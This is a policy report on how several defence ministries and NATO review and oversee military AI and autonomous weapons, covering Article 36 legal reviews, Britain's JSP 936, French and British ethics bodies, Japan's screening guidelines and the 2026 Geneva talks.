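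British military lawyers work in a satellite office of the ministry, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre. The experts they consult must confirm the facts before the lawyers sign their advice, which another lawyer then checks. A committee like Belgium's includes a doctor and a technical adviser from the start. The British lawyers have to know whom to ask, but they can choose different experts for each weapon.

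In New Zealand, the Director of Defence Legal Services can alone block a weapon, and the rules provide no appeal. None of the expert committees has as much power, so a broad membership does not make a body stronger.

### A tank-hunting munition before the Dutch commission

The Dutch procedure has three stages: investigation, advice and decision. If the Royal Netherlands Army wanted to buy the tank-hunting munition from an American company, its procurement staff would email a request to the secretary of the Advisory Commission on International Law and Conventional Weapons Use. The secretary, who is also the ministry's deputy director of legal affairs, chairs the working group that investigates.

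The Dutch review group draws its members from ten parts of the defence ministry and armed forces. Unlike the Pentagon's group, it includes the service that wants the weapon. It can invite outside experts and often consults specialists within the ministry.

The Dutch review group starts with the company's technical specifications. If these are not enough, it can have the Army test the munition, set requirements for the company's own tests, or turn to an institute such as the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. When it lacks the time or money for tests, it at least checks the company's data against open sources. It never accepts a company's word that a weapon is lawful. It may give weight to an American legal review if the United States is willing to explain its reasoning, or if the Dutch have learned to trust American reviews. Although these reviews are classified, the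 Pentagon can release some information from them when it exports a weapon.

According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Dutch reviewers do not usually treat reliability as part of the legal review, because the purchasing process already covers it. That division makes sense for a shell, where the main worry is that it might explode too early and kill the gun crew. It is a poor fit for the tank-hunting munition, because attacking a tractor it has mistaken for a tank is both a reliability problem and a legal one. The reviewers do consider a weapon's targeting problems, and they can take reliability data into account if somebody provides it, but for this munition they should require that data.

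The working group then drafts an opinion by consensus and sends it to the commission, which also decides by consensus. The Chief of Defence chairs the commission, and the director of legal affairs is the deputy chair. The head of the procurement organisation, which delivers the weapons, is also a member and has a say in the advice, but cannot overrule the lawyers because every member has to agree.

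The minister of defence makes the final decision to approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it. By 2017 the Dutch had approved very few weapons without conditions. The minister might approve this munition on condition that it is not launched near villages and is reviewed again in two years. The forces would have to obey these conditions, which the ministry would put into the operating instructions or an order from the Chief of Defence.

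If the working group expects to reject the munition, it tells the Army early, so that the Army can withdraw the request or propose something else. A count of formal rejections would therefore make the commission look more lenient than it is. The Army has no formal right of appeal, but the commission can revisit an opinion, and it changed one extensively in 2015.

### What lawyers need from the engineers

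Belgium has used test data well for a simpler kind of weapon, non-lethal projectiles. Engineers at its Royal Military Academy fired them at stand-ins for the human body and built computer models of the impact. The Belgian commission used such studies to suggest lawful ways of using these weapons, and recommended guidelines for users on safe distances. A projectile's impact at a given distance will be much the same next year, but a reviewer can't assume that software that learns will keep behaving as it did in tests.

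Buchan argues that lawyers must understand how developers trained a system and what the test results mean, though they need not be engineers. They also have to consider gaps in the training data and enemy tricks, such as altering a school bus so that the weapon mistakes it for a military transport.

A harder problem is that developers cannot always explain why a neural network, a common form of AI that learns from examples, reached its result. Buchan goes a little too far in warning that a weapon with an excellent record of telling soldiers from civilians may then owe its success to "more luck than judgement", because luck becomes an unlikely explanation after many varied trials. An explanation matters more for conditions that nobody tested. If engineers know that the software recognises tanks by their tracks, a lawyer can ask whether it will mistake a bulldozer for a tank.

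In Buchan's view, the technical experts have to satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may limit the system to defence, to stable surroundings or to use under constant direct human control. Requiring constant control would defeat the purpose of the tank-hunting munition, which has to work when jamming cuts its link. If no such limit is practical and sufficient, the reviewers may have to conclude that the weapon cannot lawfully be fielded.

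Germany's list of required documents is a good start for such a review. The steering group should receive a technical description of the weapon's intended use, actual effects, reliability and remaining risks. It can also ask for further expertise and need not rely only on industry's account. The list does not specifically mention training data, so the group would have to ask for it when reviewing an AI weapon.

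### Software that recommends targets

Article 36 covers means of warfare as well as weapons, so a review may have to include software that does not fire a weapon. Buchan argues that Lavender and two related Israeli systems used in Gaza are means of warfare because they help people choose targets, even though people make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not qualify.

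The German definition supports this reading. It covers any object that directly influences offensive or defensive capabilities "without being a weapon". Norwegian rules also call for a legal assessment of systems that support operational planning. American policy requires a review only of weapons and weapon systems, so whether software must be reviewed depends largely on whether it is an integral part of one. A targeting program that serves many different weapons could therefore require a legal review in Germany but not in the United States.

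Lawyers in some countries can therefore examine such a program without deciding whether it is an autonomous weapon, the question that divided American experts in 2026.

### Does a learning system need repeated review?

A significantly modified weapon counts as new under Article 36, so it needs another review. Buchan would apply the same test to AI by asking whether a change is material. A program that defends a military's own networks needs another review if engineers modify it to attack the enemy's, but a drone that has only been made lighter to save fuel does not. On this view, states do not have to keep AI weapons under continuous legal review.

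By contrast, Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception through purchase and into service. The United Kingdom falls somewhere in between, since its defence ministry said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to further review.

Buchan's test works well when engineers replace one version of the software with another, because somebody decides on the change and can ask a lawyer about it. It works less well for a system that keeps learning in the field. The vehicle described in an earlier section, which gradually learned to avoid brown ground, changed without anyone deciding to modify it, so lawyers would hear of a material change only if somebody was watching for one.

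However, full reviews at every step would be impractical. Sweden's delegation was conducting two or three reviews a year in 2017. Reviewing a single weapon after each monthly update would require 12 reviews a year, at least four times the delegation's total.

CSIS proposed naming in advance the changes that call for another senior review, and this could work for legal reviews too. The forces could also switch off a system's learning in the field and accept only new versions that engineers have tested. Existing rules allow both. Belgium's commission must revisit its advice when new information appears, and a Dutch opinion can require another review after a certain time.

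Buchan argues that a state must conduct a new review when its international obligations change. Norway's rules call for reviews of existing weapons, where necessary, when this happens. They also call for reviewers to consider rules likely to bind Norway in the near future.

### Conditions that travel with the weapon

A review body cannot certify that every future attack with a weapon will be lawful, because some of the most important rules in war depend on circumstances that no reviewer can know in advance. For example, an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and both may differ from one street to the next. The body can still find out where the weapon makes the law harder to obey.

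Buchan describes an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests it tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer should turn those results into a checklist for commanders, who must decide whether the day's conditions match those in which the vehicle performed well.

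This only works if the checklist reaches them. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting in Sydney wanted the users of autonomous weapons and their legal advisers to know which conditions a review had covered and what limits it had set. The Dutch system is strong here because conditions become orders, whereas American reviewers depend on someone else to turn their advice into rules.

### What the UN talks have proposed on reviews

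States have discussed national reviews for years in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and several have proposed them as a practical way to ensure that these weapons comply with the law. In *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (2017), Australia's Permanent Mission in Geneva encouraged further discussion of Article 36 reviews and called a sweeping ban on autonomous weapons premature. Australia followed with a paper on its own review process in April 2018, which appears in a document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

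France recommended in 2020 that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together. In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a set of principles and good practices, including some for legal reviews.

Australia has also convened expert meetings outside the formal talks. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) summarises the second, which brought experts from eight states to Sydney in April 2024. At the third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts described how their countries review autonomous weapons, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

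States share this information voluntarily, and they share procedures more than findings. A government can explain who sits on its committee without revealing a weapon's weaknesses, and a country with no review body can copy the committee's structure. But other states still cannot tell whether the committee ever rejects a weapon. Buchan notes that secrecy adds to doubts about whether states carry out reviews rigorously, or at all.

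Another dispute in the talks affects what reviewers must look for. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that most states in 2025 endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that the law of war already implies a requirement for such control and judgment. The United States regarded them as useful guidance on obeying the law, but not as legal requirements in themselves. If Austria is right, a lawyer must reject a weapon that leaves its commander too little control, whereas on the American view the lawyer can approve it and leave the question of control to policy officials.

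The same paper describes growing support for banning autonomous weapons that forces cannot use in compliance with the law of war, and restricting the rest. These two categories closely match the two outcomes of an Article 36 review, so existing review bodies could apply such rules without a new procedure.

### The agreement of 21 November 2026

The UN expert group's mandate expired in 2026, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. On 21 November they agreed only to further talks to develop new rules within two years, without deciding whether those rules would be binding.

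Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. A diplomat from a country that favoured new law said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Jurist also blamed American and Russian opposition for the outcome in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

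The same disagreement could easily return in 2028, because the states that resisted a binding mandate will still be taking part. Bruun and colleagues point out that supporters of a treaty could move the talks to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or outside the UN altogether, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A treaty negotiated in either way could be stricter, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons might not join it.

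If the new rules take the form of a binding agreement, reviewers in states that join will have to apply it to new weapons and, on Buchan's reading, re-examine those they have already approved. A non-binding text would leave the legal test in Article 36 unchanged, although ministries could still adopt the new rules as policy.

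## How do other defence ministries oversee military AI beyond legal review?

A lawyer can find a weapon lawful without deciding whether its software is reliable enough, who answers for its mistakes, or whether the country wants such a weapon. Some other defence ministries deal with some of these questions outside legal review. Britain relies on a senior officer in each part of its ministry, France puts broad questions to an ethics committee, and Japan screens research projects. NATO has a board that works on these questions for its members and has worked on a common standard.

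### One British rulebook for all military AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers AI throughout the ministry, from personnel software to weapons. Staff have to follow instructions marked "must", while those marked "should" are good practice that they follow as far as they can.

JSP 936 is much broader than Directive 3000.09. The American directive applies to weapons, so experts argue over whether it covers a program that recommends targets. JSP 936 expressly covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images and tools that suggest courses of action to commanders, so British officials don't have to decide whether such a program is a weapon before applying it.

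The rules do not list permitted or forbidden systems. The ministry argues that compliance depends on how a system performs its task rather than on the task itself, and it expects that developers can make most concepts acceptable. British policy calls for "meaningful human control", a phrase close to the one American diplomats rejected in Geneva. But the ministry achieves this control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves officials about as much room for judgment as the American standard does.

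Suppose the British Army developed the tank-hunting munition from earlier sections. The development team would have to define the conditions in which the software works, which engineers call the operational design domain. These might be dry, open country in daylight. The team would then have to test the munition across those conditions and show that it behaves safely outside them, for example by breaking off an attack when snow covers the ground. It would also need separate data for training, testing and final verification, and a different team would use the verification data.

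For some of these tests, the ministry suggests using the person or older system that the AI replaces as a benchmark. Developers may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier. Suppose artillery crews attack the wrong vehicle in 2 percent of missions. The munition would have to do at least as well, and about 150 independent trials without such an error would support that claim with 95 percent confidence. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't account for the number of attacks. If the munition were so cheap that the Army launched ten times as many, the same error rate would produce ten times as many mistakes.

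A team that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it, as long as the team assesses and manages the extra risk. The cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were unfinished in 2024.

### How a high-risk case rises

Every British defence AI project needs an ethical risk assessment at the start, and another whenever a change in its scope or outputs alters the risk. Staff give the risk one of five ratings, based on how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The organisation running the project handles moderate and minor risks itself. Major risks go to a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. The most serious risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

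The rating depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. This is reasonable for proven safeguards, but it can hide a serious danger. Suppose the munition would be a severe risk near villages, and a map boundary in its software reduces the rating to moderate. The Army could then approve the project itself. If an enemy's false navigation signals made the munition miscalculate its position, the boundary would fail and the risk would be severe again, but nobody above the Army would have examined it.

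The ministry gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", which includes weapons that physically strike a target, and to novel or contentious uses. Teams must refer such projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, when the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. The wording does not clearly require referral for every AI weapon. Whether a project is referred still depends largely on how its own organisation rates it, much as an American component first decides whether its weapon needs senior review.

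Britain has no equivalent of the four American exemptions, though. A supervised gun that defends a ship would still need a risk rating if it used AI, even if the rating were low. The ministry has not made its detailed scoring toolkit generally available, so outsiders cannot easily check what rating a particular weapon should receive.

### Officers who answer for the process

Each major UK defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have done so, including the Army, the UK Hydrographic Office and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. The officers make sure that their organisations have suitable procedures, training and ways to escalate serious risks. They do not build, test or certify AI systems, and they can delegate some of their duties to specialists.

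The organisation's executive board must send the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance every year, with evidence that an auditor could check. Responsibility must also pass from one officer to the next without a gap, so when a research laboratory hands the munition to the Army, the Army's officer must understand and accept the risk. If Britain bought the munition from an American company, the officer would have to be satisfied that it met British policy, whatever senior officials in Washington had decided.

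Naming an officer makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked. But the officer works for the organisation that wants the weapon, whereas most members of the Pentagon's working group come from offices that do not buy weapons. JSP 936 partly addresses this by calling for an ethics manager and an independent assurance mechanism on large or ethically risky projects. It uses "should" for both, so a project can go ahead without them.

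The British rules are stronger than the 2023 American directive once a weapon is in service. Users must monitor the AI's performance and check that it is still operating in the conditions its developers planned for. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. In the earlier example, where three munitions attacked lorries carrying steel pipes, a British unit would have a strong reason to stop using the munition at once. The American directive has no procedure for suspending an approval.

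### What the British evidence covers

In its 2025 report, the ministry described its work on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority said they were not yet using AI. The most significant problem across all the statements was a shortage of qualified people. The ministry found that organisations managed ethical risks in different ways, which it considered appropriate because the risks differed.

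The report summarises what the organisations said about themselves. It supports the claim that the officers exist and are organising their work, but does not show how many projects reached the Second Permanent Secretary or whether anyone halted a weapon.

*AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, found practical difficulties in applying JSP 936 and a need for better assurance methods, according to a summary by the news aggregator Pulse Augur. This is consistent with the ministry's own view that it has not finished turning general policy into guidance for particular uses.

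Ministers nevertheless rely on these processes when they answer questions about autonomous weapons. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the armed forces could legally require AI companies under contract to run fully autonomous lethal operations. The defence minister Luke Pollard replied by citing the ministry's "rigorous" procurement, assurance and governance, its legal obligations and its ethical principles (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2026).

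*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and more transparency about how the ministry uses AI. Testing is already formally mandatory, so the call for transparency matters more. The oversight workload is also growing. The government's investment plan provides more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030, and in August 2026 Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data.

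The Ukrainian data could make British software much better at recognising real vehicles in mud, smoke and camouflage. But the rule that teams must record where data came from, starting at the point of collection, may be hard to apply to it, because a drone crew under fire may not have noted which camera it used or how anyone confirmed that a burning vehicle was a tank.

### The British ethics panel

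Outsiders have advised the UK Ministry of Defence through its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which it set up in 2021. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel* states that the panel has no decision-making authority. The panel advises on and criticises principles and policies, and no rule requires a project team to bring a weapon to it.

The panel's membership is unusually mixed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) list academics, an executive from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Richard Moyes of the advocacy group Article 36 among the attendees at the panel's eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025. A member on exchange at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office attended in a personal capacity.

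Members of the UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel have little time for this work. They commit an average of two hours a quarter to meetings, under the *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel Terms of Reference* (2020). According to Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023), a member told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that the panel had so far only given feedback on drafts, and that in an hour and a half the experts "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues.

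The panel's work later moved closer to real projects. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency briefed members on how they were applying JSP 936, and that the ministry asked for advice on their methods. The panel still had no power to delay a project.

Its December 2025 discussion covered software that helps commanders choose targets. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued that a false output causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The ministry should therefore concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the software. Panel members wanted clear ways for people to disagree with a machine. They also worried that the military could gradually design its legal and ethical checks around what the machines need, a change that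 no test of a single system would detect.

At the same meeting, members asked to meet more often, having last met in February. The ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future and was considering how to update its policy on responsible AI. JSP 936 provides for a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026.

The panel may no longer exist. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, a 2026 account by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, reports that the ministry has replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The ministry's page on the panel does not mention a replacement. If the account is right, what matters most is whether the new group includes critics such as Moyes or mainly people who can help the ministry adopt AI faster.

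Drone Wars UK also reports that ministers gave a new £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". It is unclear whether these exemptions affect JSP 936. They could matter a great deal, because the investment committee that reviews major ethical risks is also part of the ministry's normal financial controls.

### France's ethics committee

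France's defence ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, dates from January 2020. Its members are civilians as well as military officers, so some of its advice comes from outside the chain of command. The committee gives the armed forces minister opinions on general questions, but it does not approve individual weapons or monitor them in service.

The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (29 April 2021) focuses on software that takes over critical decisions or the functions of a commander, such as choosing which vehicle to attack. It begins by setting aside weapons in which machines handle only simple, non-critical functions. An autopilot that holds a drone at a steady height would be an example.

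It then separated fully autonomous lethal weapons, known in French as SALA, from lethal weapons that include some autonomy, known as SALIA. It urged France to renounce SALA and to remain free to develop SALIA. SDQuébec (2021) lists the committee's four reasons for renouncing fully autonomous weapons:

- They would break the chain of command.
- They would conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be able to direct its armed forces freely.
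- They would offer no assurance of respect for the law of war.
- They would be contrary to military ethics.

The most distinctive argument is the constitutional one, that a government loses some control of its own forces when it launches a weapon able to go beyond its orders, even if the weapon happens to hit a lawful target. The argument is weaker against a weapon that can act only within a fixed area, for a fixed time and against one type of target. The committee's chair, Bernard Pêcheur, expected other states to use autonomous systems fairly soon, and terrorist groups to try. France would therefore be giving up a kind of weapon that it expected others to have.

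The boundary between SALA and SALIA is less clear than their names suggest. In its first response, quoted by the news site ActuIA, the ministry condemned weapons that could change their own rules for using lethal force beyond the limits originally set. SDQuébec's account of the committee's opinion emphasises whether a person can take back control as a last resort. *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, a report from the French business school EGE, describes SALA as weapons that select and engage targets without sufficient human intervention.

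Whether the tank-hunting munition is fully autonomous may depend on the definition. It is not fully autonomous by the ministry's description, because it cannot rewrite its own rules. But it might fail the committee's test, because nobody can retake control once jamming has cut its radio link. By the business school's description, it depends on whether drawing a boundary and launching the munition count as enough intervention. France's rejection of "fully autonomous" weapons may rule out far less than an American reader would assume, because Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons much more broadly.

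The ministry called the 2021 opinion independent and promised to study it before taking a position. According to the EGE report, the opinion consolidated France's policy of rejecting SALA and permitting SALIA under strict conditions. The committee can thus influence policy on a whole class of weapons, although it has no formal power and the minister can ignore its advice.

The Comité d'éthique de la défense has since issued a broader opinion on AI in the armed forces, with 9 principles and 12 recommendations, at the request of the then minister, Sébastien Lecornu. France had already created a ministerial agency for defence AI in May 2024 to give the ministry control over the technology. The committee publishes opinions, so anyone can compare its advice with what the ministry later does, but readers cannot learn from them whether a particular French drone has met the conditions for SALIA.

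### Japan's screening of research projects

Japan's guidelines for AI in defence equipment focus on research and development. The defence minister, Gen Nakatani, announced them on 6 June 2025. According to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025), the ministry introduced the guidelines because it wants to use AI to maintain the country's defences as warfare changes and the population shrinks rapidly. Yamaguchi (2026) dates the ministry's work on AI to the mid-2010s but finds that it gained momentum after the ministry adopted an AI strategy in July 2024 and these guidelines a year later.

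The Japan Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) covers systems still in research and development, as its title indicates. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'* describes the three stages of the process as reviews of risk, law and technology.

Officials first sort equipment into high and low risk, mainly by how much the AI influences destructive force. A missile that uses AI to identify its target would be high risk, while software that plans supply routes would probably be low risk. In the legal stage, officials check whether the equipment can comply with the law and whether its design keeps people properly involved. The technical stage covers issues such as reliability, safety and whether operators can understand the system. The guidelines also require clear human responsibility.

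Unlike the Pentagon, Japan will not permit research or development of lethal autonomous weapons in which AI selects and engages targets without human intervention. Whether this rules out the tank-hunting munition depends on what counts as intervention. Japan could not develop it in its present form if a person must approve each target, but the project might continue if a commander need only choose the valley and order the launch. If Japan refused the project early, engineers would at least not have spent years building the weapon.

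The Japan Times reports that the ministry's own officials screen the projects, which makes it hard for them to be objective. It adds that the reviews depend on how much companies disclose about AI data they regard as intellectual property. American testers have the same difficulty with contractors, but officials reviewing a project at the research stage may have no finished product to test themselves.

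A guideline for research does not by itself provide for monitoring weapons in service. Its title also makes it unclear whether the guideline covers finished weapons that Japan buys abroad. Other Japanese rules, including legal review, may fill these gaps.

Japan's Ministry of Defense has published its *Responsible AI Application Guideline* (2025) and a summary of it. The guideline explains how its five chapters carry out a commitment in the 2024 strategy. Both documents describe how officials are supposed to screen a project, but neither records which projects they have approved or refused.

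Pressure to move faster is growing in Japan too. In a September 2026 analysis, the defence ministry called for "maximum use of AI while maintaining human involvement", according to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). An official warned that Japan would find it hard to work with American forces if it could not keep up with them. The officials who screen weapons must therefore protect human involvement while their ministry worries about falling behind the United States, which has no ban on autonomous weapons.

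### NATO's board and its common standard

NATO's defence ministers agreed in October 2022 to create the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose main task is to help allies apply NATO's principles for responsible AI. The principles date from October 2021 and were revised in July 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. They call for clear human responsibility and "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

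The board advises the allies. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence says the board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI and good methods of managing risk. British officials intend to use the results when they revise their own rules, so the board's advice would bind British staff only after Britain adopted it. The British rules do not describe the board's membership, so it is unclear whether outside experts sit on it alongside the allies' representatives. The rules also give the board no part in approving a British weapon or monitoring one in service.

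A common standard could save a lot of duplicated work. A British officer who receives an American munition has to be satisfied that it meets British policy. A certificate that both countries trusted could provide much of the evidence about data, testing and cyber security. It would be less helpful on human control, because an American reviewer could approve more autonomy than British policy allows.

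Progress on the standard has been slow. When the board started work on it in February 2023, NATO expected to finish by the end of that year. In November 2024, JSP 936 still described the standard as under development. On 20 October 2026, the UK government answered a question about how Britain works with other countries to regulate military AI (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). It mentioned work with NATO allies on responsible use, but not the board or the standard.

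### Shorter accounts of five other countries

India has taken steps that resemble parts of the British system. Its Defence AI Council, chaired by the defence minister, guides the adoption of AI. In October 2024 the Chief of Defence Staff launched the *Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* framework, which gives developers and evaluators common criteria for judging whether military AI is reliable, safe and transparent. The framework is more like a set of test criteria than a review body.

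South Korea has been the most visible internationally. It hosted the 2024 summit on responsible military AI, which produced a non-binding plan of action. Britain also co-sponsors the process that the summit was part of. Israel's official statements at the United Nations deal mainly with legal review.

China published a position paper in December 2021 that urged states to keep weapons under human control. Russia accepts human control in principle but argues that each state should decide how to exercise it. Cole and Wilkinson report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in the war. They do not say who approved the drone or what tests it had passed.

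These statements and plans are poor evidence of how any of the five ministries examines a particular weapon. They also do not show that a ministry lacks oversight, because it may keep its procedures secret or divide the work among ordinary testing and purchasing offices. The Pentagon's record shows how much public documents can leave out, since it has published its rules in detail but almost nothing about the reviews.

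### The arrangements compared

The table includes two of the legal review bodies from the previous section, and most of their details date from 2017. The entry for the Pentagon's working group reflects the 2023 directive.

| Body | Advises or decides | Outsiders | When a weapon reaches it | Role once in service | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon working group | Advises | No outside members | When a component asks, and at both stages of senior review | No duty to monitor | No charter or reviews; the directive is public |
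| Norwegian legal committee | Advises, with significant weight | Members come from defence bodies | When a unit asks, or on its own initiative | Can re-examine weapons when the law changes | Annual report goes to the Chief of Defence |
| Dutch legal commission | Advises the minister, whose decision is binding | Can invite outside experts | When an armed service asks | Can require a later review | Opinions go to officials who need them |
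| British officers and approval chain | Officers oversee the process; officials or ministers decide | None required | At the outset, and after material changes | Monitoring, and withdrawal if the AI misbehaves | Main rules and a 2025 summary |
| British ethics panel | Advises | Yes | No regular route; it has discussed case studies | None | Members, terms and minutes |
| French ethics committee | Advises | Yes, civilians as well as officers | It considers general questions | None | Opinions |
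| Japanese screening | Ministry officials decide | Officials do the screening | During research and development | Outside the guideline's scope | Guideline and summary |
| NATO board | Advises allies | Unclear | No role in approving British weapons | None under British rules | NATO has published its principles |

The bodies with the most outside members have the least contact with individual weapons. The British panel and the French committee can criticise policy in public, but neither routinely sees test results for a munition. The Pentagon's group and Japan's officials can see much more, but they work in private. Of the bodies in the table, the Dutch commission comes closest to combining outside expertise with access to individual weapons, because it can invite experts from outside to help review a particular weapon.

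Timing affects what a reviewer can achieve. Britain and Japan can both stop a dangerous idea before it becomes expensive, but officials have only plans to judge at that stage. Britain also has the strongest rule for a weapon that goes wrong later, but the rule depends on a unit noticing the fault, reporting it and giving up a weapon it may badly need. The Pentagon's two reviews come between these stages. Reviewers have better evidence than a research proposal can offer, but the working group has no continuing role.

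The British mandate covers nearly all military AI, so it avoids the American argument over whether targeting software is a weapon. But Britain's senior officers must then divide their attention between weapons and office software, while their organisations report a shortage of qualified staff. The Pentagon's narrower mandate lets its group concentrate on the most dangerous weapons, but a component can keep a doubtful case from the group by misclassifying it.

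Most of this comparison is between written rules. British officials have reported on their own progress, and the panel's minutes show what it discussed. The French opinions contain advice that the ministry has visibly followed in its general policy. The evidence here for Japan and NATO consists of guidelines and plans. None of these documents describes a named weapon that reviewers stopped or forced a ministry to redesign, so we cannot tell from them which arrangement works best. How well an arrangement protects people may depend on whether staff follow the rules as well as on how strict the rules are.
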